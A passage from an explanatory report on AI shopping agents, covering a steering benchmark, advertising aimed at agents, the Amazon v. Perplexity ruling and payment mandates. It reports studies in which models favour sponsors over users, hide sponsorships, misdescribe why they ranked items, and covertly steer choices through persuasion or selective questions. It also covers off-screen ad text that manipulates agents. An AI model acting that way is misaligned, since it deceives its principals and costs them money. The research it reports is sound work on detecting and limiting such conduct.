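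Li and colleagues compared the harness with ordinary Browser Use and with a version that received the same advice in a prompt but not the specification or the tool.

| Test, with steering on | Browser Use | With prompt | With harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail shop, GPT-5.6 Terra, low effort | 11.7% | 30.0% | 66.7% |
| Large catalogs, GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0% | 13.3% | 80.0% |

The harness took 2.3 times as many steps as ordinary Browser Use and 2.6 times as long. The prompt added almost as much work, taking 1.9 times as many steps and 2.2 times as long, so most of the improvement can't come from the agent working longer. Telling an agent to be thorough seems to be much less effective than making it prove that it has been. The extra time is easier to justify when buying a laptop than when buying toothpaste.

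In the large catalogs, the agent succeeded in one of 15 purchases (6.7%) with the specification alone and ten (66.7%) with the verification tool alone. This fits the earlier finding that the agent stopped on page 1, since a clear record of the user's wishes doesn't help an agent that never sees the right product. Some agents also searched more widely just because the tool was available. With the full harness, the agent succeeded in 12 purchases, but the test had only five tasks with three runs of each, so the difference between ten and 12 is too small to show whether the specification adds anything to the tool.

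In the lodging marketplace, the harness raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score from 16.7% (two of 12 bookings) to 50% (six of 12). This is encouraging, but 12 bookings are too few to establish how well the method transfers.

The harness suits CAVEAT particularly well because every catalog is finite and one product is always the best choice. A real shop could load results endlessly without showing a total, so the agent would have no total to quote. If one laptop is lighter and another cheaper, neither rules out the other, and the agent would have to ask the user which matters more. That might be the right thing to do, but it leaves more of the work to the user.

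A thorough search can also trigger a robot check. CAVEAT's marketplaces show one after 80 requests in five minutes, so an agent that opened all 88 result pages in that time would see it. Only about 1% of runs triggered the check, perhaps because most agents looked at so little.

### Training a smaller model

Some people may prefer a small open model that runs on their own computer, for privacy and to avoid depending on a large provider. One such model, Qwen3.5-27B, never bought the right product in 16 retail tasks with ordinary Browser Use. The harness raised its score to only 4.2%, because the model couldn't follow the procedure reliably.

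Li and colleagues trained the smaller model in two stages. They first had GPT-5.6 Sol shop with the harness in a separate, simpler store, and trained the smaller model to imitate its successful runs. They then let the smaller model attempt CAVEAT's laptop tasks and had GPT-5.6 Sol generate the action it would have taken at each point. This second stage taught the smaller model to recover from its own errors, which rarely appear in a stronger model's demonstrations.

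With the harness, the trained model, CAVEAT-27B, made 11 correct purchases out of 48 (22.9%) on the same 16 tasks, none of which involved laptops. It had made two before training. In the lodging marketplace, it made two correct bookings out of 12, while the untrained model made none. Some of what the model learned carried over to other products, but a user would still get the wrong one most of the time.

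### From the benchmark to real shops

The fall from 78.6% to 17.3% is not an estimate of how often agents fail on real sites. CAVEAT turned on all eight mechanisms at once, although its result for sponsored placement suggests that one common mechanism can cause most of the harm. More importantly, its shops never favor the best product. Real platforms sometimes do, since they want customers to come back. If the best product were favored in half of all searches, and steering did no harm then, the average loss would be about 31 points instead of 61.

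Real shops can also be worse than CAVEAT's, because some lie. CAVEAT's shops also never learn from the agents that visit them. The platform in Affonso's simulation learned which displays worked on its buyer, and a real platform could adapt to a popular checking tool, for instance by splitting one product into dozens of nearly identical listings. The number of tasks is also small. Most of the detailed experiments used the 20 retail tasks, and the result for large catalogs comes from five tasks.

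Apparently nobody has published CAVEAT results for models newer than GPT-5.6. Li and colleagues tested no Claude or Gemini model. The closest evidence on a later model concerns permissions, not purchases. *Visual Authority Drift* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna and two open models on tasks where an agent had to grant a website only the access it needed. When the page highlighted and preselected a broader permission, GPT-6 Luna completed all the single-permission tasks but chose the correct permission only 40% of the time.

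A separate check worked well there too. Wang and colleagues had a second copy of the model judge the choice from a text list of the options, without seeing the page, and both copies reconsidered if they disagreed. All three models then chose correctly in 96 to 100% of these tasks. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, one of the open models, a prompt asking for the minimum permission raised the rate from 26% to 68%, while the check raised it to 96%. Hiding the page removes the influence of color and highlighting, but it wouldn't be enough in CAVEAT, where the second copy would see only the products the first had found.

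## Advertising addressed to AI agents

Sponsored placement, an ordinary kind of ad that shops already sell to reach people, did more damage in CAVEAT than any other single mechanism. Sellers can also write content specifically for agents, and advertisers can pay the company that supplies an agent for influence over what the agent recommends.

| Kind of advertising | Who pays | Who receives the money |
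|---|---|---|
| Ads made for people that an agent happens to see | The advertiser | The website that shows the ad |
| Content written for the agent | The seller, or a merchant that pays commission | Whoever writes the text, or the operator of a tool the agent uses |
| Influence inside the agent | The advertiser | The agent's supplier |

Websites often charge for each view or click, so an advertiser may pay for an ad that only software saw. A marketplace earns nothing when a seller rewrites a product title to attract agents, which gives it a reason to forbid the practice and sell placements instead. The agent's supplier has the most control, because its instructions apply on every website the agent visits.

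### Ads made for people

*Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?* (Stöckl and Nitu, 2025) tested agents on a mock hotel-booking site with ten requests, most of them for romantic trips. A banner on the site advertised a romantic hotel in Paris. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each clicked it 59 times in 100 runs, and nearly all of those clicks ended in a booking. When the banner's text was made part of an image, with a button on top, clicks fell to 18 for GPT-4o and 27 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but rose from 29 to 47 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

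When asked for something cheap, the agents in at least 90% of runs chose a €139 hotel that the banner didn't mention. It isn't possible to tell from the clicks how many bookings the banner caused, because the site had no version without ads, and the advertised hotel also appeared in the normal listings and suited many of the requests.

In a follow-up, *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) isolated the effect of an ad's format. They copied an Austrian newspaper's website and asked agents to take out a subscription. Banners at the side of the page also offered one. No agent clicked a banner that was only a picture, even when the picture included the words "Order Now". When the researchers put a real button over the picture, the three agents that read the page's code clicked it in five to seven of ten runs. A line of off-screen text, which screen readers for blind people can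 read aloud, produced clicks in nine or ten of ten runs. OpenAI's Operator, which works from screenshots, ignored the side banners in every version it saw.

An ad could also lead agents to spend money. When asked to enter any sweepstakes on the site, the agents found an offer that combined 20% off a subscription with a chance to win a trip. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet bought the subscription every time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash bought it in seven of ten runs. The researchers had supplied card details for tasks that might need them, which an agent could take as permission to pay. But a user who asks to enter a prize draw probably expects it to be free. The same agents didn't subscribe when a paywall blocked an article they had to summarize, so they seem to have paid only when the task required it.

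These agents date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may read images and video better.

### Content written for agents

The off-screen text in the newspaper test was written for software. Sellers can write any listing for software too. In ACES, rewriting a product's title without false claims raised its market share by more than 20 percentage points in some cases.

*Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a dishonest seller could sway AI models' rankings without breaking a marketplace's rules. Eight commercial models ranked lists of seven items, which were beauty products, supplements, jobs or holiday rentals. One listing in each list had been altered. The altered listing said nothing false and didn't disparage competitors, though the scheme as a whole was deceptive. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked it higher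 than before in most categories. The GPT-5.4 and Grok models mostly ranked it no higher, and sometimes lower.

The technique relies on behaviors that developers want a model to have, so a filter for misbehavior finds nothing wrong. When Davidson and colleagues asked the models directly, most recognized the material as fake, but they almost never flagged it as manipulation while ranking. A principal couldn't rely on the agent's explanation either. About 30% of the explanations that mentioned the added content misdescribed its effect on the ranking. The tests used a simulated environment, so they don't show how often the technique would succeed on a live marketplace.

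Davidson and colleagues also reviewed the listing policies of 15 platforms, including Amazon, eBay, Indeed and Airbnb. All 15 require sellers to describe their own offers truthfully. Three forbid unfair claims about competitors, and eight forbid manipulating search rankings, for example by stuffing a listing with keywords. None has rules to protect AI agents that read listings. A language model classified the policies and the researchers only spot-checked the results, so individual classifications could be wrong.

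Davidson and colleagues propose a clause they call "instruction integrity". It would forbid sellers from creating content that steers an AI system reading the listing, either by giving it instructions or by hijacking its reasoning or its search for information. Under the clause, a seller who did this would be at fault even if never caught. Davidson and colleagues accept that checking how every listing affects agents would be too expensive, but hope occasional spot checks would deter some sellers.

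Read literally, the clause's ban on steering is also too broad. It covers any listing that a seller improves for AI readers, including an accurate title that puts the important words first. And because the clause binds only sellers, a platform could adopt it and keep steering agents with its own badges and rankings.

### Evidence and exploitation

Every ad tries to steer a decision, so steering alone doesn't make an ad illegitimate. Davidson and colleagues distinguish content that makes a claim readers can assess and reject from content that exploits how readers process information. A price comparison gives a person a claim to assess, while a countdown timer or a well-chosen color can influence them without any assessment. Advertisers can exploit agents more precisely than people, because they can keep testing wordings on the same model.

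Advertisers can reply that agents miss genuine offers when the information isn't machine-readable. On the newspaper site, a 12-second video showed a coupon code for two seconds. GPT-4o caught the code once in ten runs, by luck, and the other agents never did. When the researchers added a text description of the video, the agents that read page code used the description instead. A buyer looking for a discount is better off with the text. Buyers also benefit when text gives exact dimensions, stock levels and delivery costs, which an agent would otherwise have to guess or leave out of its comparison. Text descriptions also help blind people, and Nitu and colleagues cite research showing that more than half of banner ads lack useful ones.

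This is a good argument for accurate data, but it doesn't justify every use of such data. With the off-screen text, the agent went from never clicking the newspaper site's banner to almost always clicking it, although the offer stayed the same. If the agent chose that banner because it couldn't read the others, the text gave the advertiser an advantage unrelated to the product. Researchers could check this by giving every seller the same format and seeing whether the advantage disappears, which would mean it came from the format. Any advantage that remains probably comes from the product.

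Some cases would still be hard to classify, because sellers can write the same title for different reasons. A seller might move "waterproof" to the front of a title because buyers care about it, or because tests showed that one model gives extra weight to the first few words.

Qiu and Mei propose a measure that doesn't depend on the seller's motive:

commercial influence = chance of choosing the product with the intervention − chance without it

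For a rewritten title in ACES, the measure is the market share the product gained. This doesn't show whether the buyer benefited, so Qiu and Mei also ask whether users or auditors can identify the intervention, estimate its effect, and discount or reverse it. Published product data does well on these criteria because anyone can read it and compare it with the product. Even accurate wording does badly if a seller tuned it in thousands of private trials.

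### Ads inside AI assistants

ChatGPT has carried ads in the US since February 9, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI shows them on the Free and Go plans, but not on more expensive plans or to users it identifies as under 18. It later announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in August it expanded the ads to 31 European markets. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, cites research that ads are most likely to appear when users ask for product recommendations, in 10 to 14% of sessions.

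When a user asks ChatGPT which running shoes to buy, any ad appears in a labeled box below the answer. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*, OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the chat and, if the user allows personalized ads, to past chats and earlier responses to ads. Advertisers compete in a second-price auction that considers both bids and ad relevance, and the winner pays roughly what it needed to beat the runner-up. OpenAI charges by the click or by the thousand views. Search Engine Journal cites reports that early advertisers had to commit at least $200,000 and were quoted about $60 per 1,000 views, a rate at which the minimum would buy around 3.3 million views.

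OpenAI says ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and run on separate systems from the chat model. Users can see that the ads are outside the answer, but they can't check whether the answer would have been the same without advertisers.

Google similarly places ads above or below AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on its search pages, and in some markets inside them, using its existing search and shopping campaigns and auctions. Microsoft's Copilot puts ads below the answer and introduces them with an "ad voice" that explains their connection to the conversation. Perplexity says advertisers can't pay to appear in its related products, and Anthropic says Claude will stay free of ads. These are the companies' own descriptions, which Qiu and Mei compiled in May 2026.

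A retailer's assistant, such as Amazon's, can have a conflict of interest even without outside advertisers.

An ad below the answer is useful only if a person reads the page. If people let agents buy without supervision, a supplier that depends on such ads will have to find other income. It could charge a commission on sales or let advertisers pay to influence the recommendation itself.

### When the model does the selling

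Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested whether models would favor a sponsor over a user. They told 23 models, all from 2025 or earlier, to act as a booking company's assistant and suggested that they prioritize airlines that paid the company extra commission. When the user asked for a flight, the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at little more than half the price.

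Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed wealthy and 49% of those who seemed poor. When the user could afford only the cheaper ticket, they still recommended the expensive one 21% of the time.

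The company's instruction was only a suggestion, so a model could have put the user first without disobeying it. When Wu and colleagues told the models to serve only the customer, many recommended the sponsored flight less often. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended it more than 90% of the time.

Users may be able to protect themselves with a simple request, if they think to make it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the test on ten open models and two from OpenAI, adding short requests from the user. The most effective one, for a comparison table, made sponsored recommendations 47 times rarer on the open models and eliminated them on OpenAI's. The table puts both prices side by side, which makes the expensive flight hard to justify.

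In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether people follow such recommendations by having 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalog of 5,495. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20% of participants would have picked a sponsored book by chance. Some participants used a search page, and the others chatted with one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

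| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with warning and "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

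Accuracy is the share of sponsored books among those a participant named as promoted, and it is set to zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

Moving people from a search page to a chat made little difference to how often they chose sponsored books unless the model was told to persuade them. Models told to persuade described sponsored books at greater length and attached more caveats to the others. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the model played down the alternatives, though this is a correlation. ChatGPT's ads sit outside the answer, which makes them closer to the chat without instructions to persuade.

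Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels don't significantly reduce persuasion, but their estimate of a 5.7-point drop is imprecise. The margin of error runs from a 12-point drop to a tiny increase, and the labeled chats took place a few weeks after the unlabeled ones. A label may help somewhat, but more than half of the people who saw one still chose a sponsored book.

The participants didn't clearly end up with books they valued less. When they could swap the book for a dollar, 30 to 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Among those who had talked to a persuading model, about five percentage points fewer wanted to keep their book after learning which ones were sponsored. The catalog came from readers' lists of the decade's best books, so a bad choice was unlikely. The harm is much more obvious when a buyer ends up with a flight at nearly twice the price.

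### Steering through questions

An assistant can also influence the choice through the questions it asks before recommending anything. Suppose headphones A have better sound, headphones B are more comfortable, and both have the same battery life. B's seller is the sponsor. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, and a user who cares most about sound truthfully answers "comfort". An honest recommender that sees only this answer picks B.

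*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) tested whether the questions a model asks a user can steer recommendations toward a sponsored product. The users were simulated, and the recommender didn't know which product was sponsored. With neutral questions, it chose the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases (40%). When the questioning model was told to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's, the figure rose to 70%. The user got a worse product in 12 cases and a better one in none.

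Choices did not change when the questioning model was told only that the platform would benefit from one product and was asked to stay helpful. The experiment therefore shows that a platform could deliberately steer choices this way, but not that assistants start doing so on their own when they carry ads. All the cases followed one simple template with two products, and no real shoppers took part.

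This kind of steering would be hard to detect. A second model checked 20 of the manipulated conversations and found every recommendation consistent with the user's answer, including five that were clearly worse for the user. It identified the problem when asked whether the questions had covered the important trade-offs. An auditor would therefore need to examine the questions as well as the recommendation.

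### When the principal never sees the label

On an ordinary web page, the shopper sees the word "Sponsored" next to the ad. If an agent reads the page instead, the label can still affect its choice, and in ACES it made agents somewhat less likely to buy. But the user may learn only that the agent has booked a certain hotel, not that the hotel paid for its position. US and EU disclosure rules assume that the user sees the ad and its label together.

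Some ads appear in the tools agents use rather than on web pages. Agents often look things up through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to call outside tools. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer et al., 2026) searched 101,363 openly accessible MCP servers in November 2026 and found evidence of ads on 579, or 0.57%. The share on servers that require a login is unknown. The paper also identified 173 advertising networks aimed at AI assistants and agents, so ads may become more common.

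Of the 579 servers, 226 returned ads in response to test queries. On about half of these, the server's operator had inserted the ads, mostly as affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission when someone buys. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads carried an explicit label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. Many tools returned different ads when a query showed an intention to buy, but the labeling stayed the same.

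Even when an ad is labeled, the agent receives the label as text and can leave it out of its answer. Wu and colleagues saw this in another flight test, where the user asked to book with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. When models mentioned a sponsored alternative, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average.

Pouryousef and colleagues propose attaching standard fields to each ad in a tool's results. The fields would label the item as sponsored, name the advertiser, and explain why the tool selected the item, what commercial relationship exists and where the link leads. The user's app would display this information itself, regardless of what the model wrote. The scheme would rely on operators to declare their ads honestly, though an app could check the declarations against affiliate codes in the links.

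If the principal isn't watching when the agent makes a purchase, the app would have to pause before paying or put the information in the receipt, by which time canceling may be difficult. The fields could also help the agent. A principal could tell it to compare every sponsored item with the cheapest unsponsored one that meets the request, which it could do reliably only if the tools marked sponsored items.

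## Amazon v. Perplexity: whether a marketplace may exclude a customer's agent

A customer can tell an agent to ignore badges or to check every sponsored item, but this only helps if the platform lets the agent in. The power to refuse entry is the platform's strongest control over agents, because a capable agent can learn to resist rankings and labels but can do nothing for its customer on a platform that has barred it.

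In the example with three laptops, an agent that reads every listing buys A, and the platform earns 5. Suppose the platform bars that agent and offers its own assistant, which recommends the top listing. A user who takes the advice buys C, which leaves the user 20 worse off and earns the platform 30. Users could still read all three listings themselves or shop elsewhere, so the platform's gain depends on how many do neither.

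When Amazon tried to shut out Perplexity's shopping agent, the AI search company asked what would happen if stores let people hire only personal shoppers who work for the store, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Cries Foul Over Perplexity's Shady Tactics in AI Shopping*.

### From a warning to an appeal

The dispute began before Perplexity released its AI agent. According to Amazon's complaint, as described by Retail Insight Network, a Perplexity tool called "Buy with Pro" was placing Amazon orders in November 2024 through accounts that Perplexity managed. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Perplexity agreed to stop when Amazon asked, but in 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant.

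Browsers identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. Amazon alleges that Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome, which made the Assistant look like a person browsing. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's claim that it put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that Perplexity got around it within 24 hours by updating the browser. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon's first block, according to Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

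Amazon sued on November 4, 2025, under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, which would have kept the Assistant off Amazon while the case continued. She had earlier indicated that the decision was close. The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

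Three judges vacated the injunction on August 4. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.

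### How Comet shops

Suppose a customer who has logged in to Amazon through Comet asks the Assistant to buy a pack of batteries for under $15. Comet requests the results page from Amazon and displays it, as Chrome would. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back an instruction, such as to open the second listing. Comet opens the listing by sending Amazon another request from the customer's computer, and the cycle repeats until the Assistant has placed the order.

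Amazon's servers therefore exchange data only with the customer's machine. Smith took this description largely from the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others to support Perplexity. Perplexity also says that Comet stores the customer's Amazon password only on the customer's device, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025).

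### Who "accesses" Amazon

To win under the CFAA, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Judge Chesney thought Amazon would probably prove all of this, and that the many hours its employees had spent building tools to block Comet met the loss requirement. The appeals judges considered only whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers.

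The act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and Smith read "whoever" to mean a person or a company. The Assistant is neither, so it could not be the one accessing Amazon's system. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2021 that access means entering a computer system or part of one, which left the question of whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to enter Amazon's system. Smith concluded that the customer had entered it with the Assistant's help, and that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves count as entry.

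Perplexity had compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't decide what to click, while the Assistant does, on instructions from Perplexity's servers. At the hearing in June, another of the judges, Eric Tung, suggested a comparison that favors Amazon, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in (Stockopedia). Smith's opinion doesn't discuss this comparison, and it relies heavily on the fact that no Perplexity computer communicated directly with Amazon's.

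Earlier cases didn't settle the matter. In 2016, the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook had told it to stop. Chesney relied on that case, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). But the Ninth Circuit had simply assumed that Power accessed Facebook, and most of its analysis concerned authorization. In a 2022 case, a district court declined to treat BrandTotal's browser extension as hacking because it passively copied data that Facebook had already sent to users. That case wasn't directly comparable either, because the Assistant does more than copy data.

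Smith also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal law in favor of the accused. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon, its customers might be guilty of helping. Smith doubted that Congress wanted to expose people to prosecution for using a browser to shop.

The reasoning on the California law is less convincing. That law also covers anyone who "causes" unauthorized access, and a server that sends a browser a command to open a page arguably causes the visit. Smith accepted that the state's definition of access might be broader, but concluded in a single paragraph that the customer was still the one accessing Amazon.

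### The evidence of harm

An injunction also requires evidence of harm that money can't easily repair. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not find the best price or delivery option and that customers would think less of Amazon as a result. Smith found this too speculative, partly because customers who chose to use the Assistant might blame it instead of Amazon.

The evidence on security was thin too. Perplexity argued that Amazon's own expert couldn't fully reproduce the risks that other researchers had described. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Smith accepted that the Assistant might introduce some risk, but weighed this against Perplexity's claim to have fixed the problems. A ban, on the other hand, would have stopped Perplexity from fully operating an expensive product and would have given consumers less choice.

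These findings concern the evidence Amazon supplied at an early stage. They don't show that Comet is safe or shops well.

### Amazon's case

Amazon has a better argument than its claim under hacking law. An agent logged in to a customer's account can spend the customer's money and see private information, and a dishonest website can mislead the agent. If something goes wrong, Amazon may have to deal with the complaint even though it never agreed to work with the agent. Finding the cause is also harder for Amazon when the agent passes for a person.

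Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision whether to take part. That principle is reasonable for a company that resells someone else's service, but it fits Comet less well because the customer already has an Amazon account and the Assistant only operates it.

Agents often buy the wrong product in tests, which gives some support to the argument about bad purchases. But the layout of the shop causes many of these mistakes, as Li and colleagues found with CAVEAT. A platform that arranges its pages to favor profitable products can't fairly cite the resulting purchases as a reason to keep agents out.

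Amazon asks agents to identify themselves, which its conditions of use already require, according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. But the line of text that identifies an agent also lets Amazon block it, and would let a platform tailor its pages to that agent's weaknesses. Perplexity would have less reason to object if Amazon promised to admit agents that identified themselves and to show them the same pages it shows everyone else.

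### Perplexity's case

Perplexity's supporters argue that people should be able to choose the software they use to visit a website. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the computer access laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. Under that reading, a website's preferences about browsers could become a matter of criminal law.

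Perplexity also says Amazon is protecting its advertising. In its appeal, it argued that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads, as Atkins (2026) reports in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*. Amazon disputes this, but it has a lot to lose, with $68 billion in advertising revenue last year, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). If agents did the shopping, advertisers might pay less for a view or a click from software, though ads would still have some value because paid positions influence agents too.

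A commercial motive wouldn't make Amazon's behavior illegal. It would matter more in an antitrust case, where a court could ask whether Amazon was using its control of the store to keep out competing assistants.

### What Amazon can still do

The ruling is narrow. Smith wrote that it creates no new legal regime for AI agents and doesn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. It is also only a prediction, based on the evidence so far, that Amazon would probably lose its claims under these two laws. That prediction could change if Amazon shows that Perplexity's servers contact Amazon's directly, or that Perplexity controls the Assistant more closely than the judges believed.

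WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents. Courts outside the circuit don't have to follow the decision.

In a footnote, Smith added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon could therefore suspend customers who use an unauthorized agent, though it might lose their business. Suing Perplexity for breach of contract may be harder, because Amazon would have to show that Perplexity itself had accepted the terms. Otherwise, Amazon would need another legal ground, such as interference with its contracts with customers.

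The ruling doesn't require Amazon to let agents in, so Amazon can also block them by technical means. On September 20, it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorized agent had violated Amazon's terms. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says the details go into secure storage and that Muse can use them without seeing them.

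Muse may also be in a weaker legal position than Comet because of where its browser runs, though customers may see little difference between the two agents. TechSpot reports that Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. If its requests reach Amazon from there, Amazon could argue that Meta's computers enter Amazon's system directly, which was the fact missing from the case against Perplexity.

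A milder measure, and one that is easier to ignore, is robots.txt, a file in which websites list the automated visitors they don't want. In November 2025, Amazon added to its list the tool that ChatGPT uses to look up live information for users, Modern Retail (2025) reported. The file isn't legally binding, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*.

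### Admitting agents on the platform's terms

Platforms can also admit some agents and decide how they shop.

| Approach | Which agents can buy | What the platform still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's own assistant | Amazon's | The recommendation and the page around it |
| eBay's user agreement | Those with eBay's permission | Ranking, labels and the permission itself |
| Open checkout protocols | Those that meet the merchant's conditions | Product data, prices, delivery defaults and acceptance of orders |

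In May 2026, Amazon put its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, in the store's search bar. It appears by default, whereas customers had to click an icon to use the previous assistant, Rufus, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). If Amazon keeps other agents out, customers who want help inside the store will have to use this one. The assistant can draw on a customer's shopping history, which may improve its suggestions. But Amazon decides how much weight those suggestions give to its own income, and the customer would have no independent agent to check them.

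Amazon also has its own shopping agent, Buy For Me, which lets people buy from other brands inside Amazon's app, according to LexisNexis. By the standard Amazon applies to Perplexity and Meta, those brands should be able to refuse the agent.

eBay relies on permission. A user agreement that took effect in February 2026 lists "buy-for-me agents" and bots based on language models among the automated tools that people may not use on the site without its consent. It specifically mentions systems that place orders without human review. Review by a person would catch some mistakes, such as the wrong size. It would do less about steering, because the person sees the item the agent picked but not the better one that eBay listed further down. eBay could also give permission only to agents whose suppliers agreed to share revenue.

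Open protocols make admitting agents more routine. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, and Google announced a similar standard in January 2026. In the OpenAI and Stripe version, a merchant supplies a list of products. When a user chooses one, the agent sends the merchant the item and delivery address, and the merchant returns a basket with the price, tax and delivery options. Once the user approves, the agent sends a payment token, and the merchant accepts or declines the order.

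This is safer than having an agent click through a page made for people. The agent doesn't need the customer's store password, and it gets the full price as data instead of finding it late in the checkout. But the merchant still writes the data. Suppose it offers a $40 headset with $9 express delivery already selected, though standard delivery is available for $4. Both prices are accurate, but an agent that accepts the default costs the customer an extra $5. Merchants can also leave their best bargains out of the list they supply to agents.

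A marketplace might influence agents even more than it does now if it sends them its endorsements as data, since badges had more effect in the text version of ACES. When an AI company ranks the products instead, as ChatGPT does with merchants' lists, some of the power to steer moves to that company.

A marketplace can also admit an agent on conditions that the customer never sees. A large marketplace could require the agent's supplier to stop the agent from mentioning lower prices on other sites, and a supplier that needed access might agree. The agent would then find the best product in the store and buy it at the listed price, and the customer would have no reason to suspect that it cost less elsewhere.

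## Mandates, loyalty duties and audits: protections for the principal

An agent can get into a store, read accurate prices and still buy the wrong product. Engineers, lawyers and consumer groups have proposed three main protections for its principal: signed records of what the principal authorized, a legal duty of loyalty for the companies behind agents, and outside audits.

One purchase can test all three protections. A user asks an agent for a laptop with at least 16 GB of memory for under $1,000. The store sells one for $800 and an equally good one for $990. The seller of the $990 laptop has paid for the top position, while the $800 laptop is on page 3. The agent stops searching before page 3 and buys the $990 laptop, so the user pays $190 more than necessary, although everything the store displayed was true.

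### What a mandate records

A mandate is a cryptographically signed, machine-readable record of what a principal has authorized an agent to buy or pay. The signature lets anyone check which key signed the record and whether the text has changed since.

Google's protocol for agent payments, AP2, is built on mandates. Its first version, set out in *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, has three kinds:

| Record | Main contents | Who signs or confirms it | Who receives it |
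|---|---|---|---|
| Intent Mandate | The request as the agent understood it, limits on the purchase, an expiry time | The user | The merchant |
| Cart Mandate | The exact items, price and delivery address | The merchant, then the user | The merchant, as proof of approval |
| Payment Mandate | The amount, and signals that an agent took part and whether the user was present | The user, on a trusted device | The card network and card issuer |

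Users who are present when the agent shops approve the finished cart. Otherwise, they sign the Intent Mandate in advance, and the agent buys within the mandate's limits.

Version 0.2, described in *Agentic Payment Protocol*, has only two kinds of mandate, a Checkout Mandate for the order and a Payment Mandate for the money. Each can be open, listing conditions, or closed, covering one specific order. For purchases made while the user is away, the user or an approved agent provider signs the open mandates, and the agent signs the closed ones with its own key. The merchant must check the order against every condition, and the company that holds the user's payment details must check the payment. These checks must run as ordinary code rather than through a language model, because the designers treat the agent as a possible attacker.

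### Why the $990 laptop passes

Suppose the user signs an open mandate for one laptop with at least 16 GB of memory at a total price under $1,000, then goes to work. The agent picks the $990 laptop, and the merchant signs an order for it. The software confirms that the order is for one laptop with enough memory and a total price under the limit. The payment goes through, and the agent receives separate receipts for the order and the payment.

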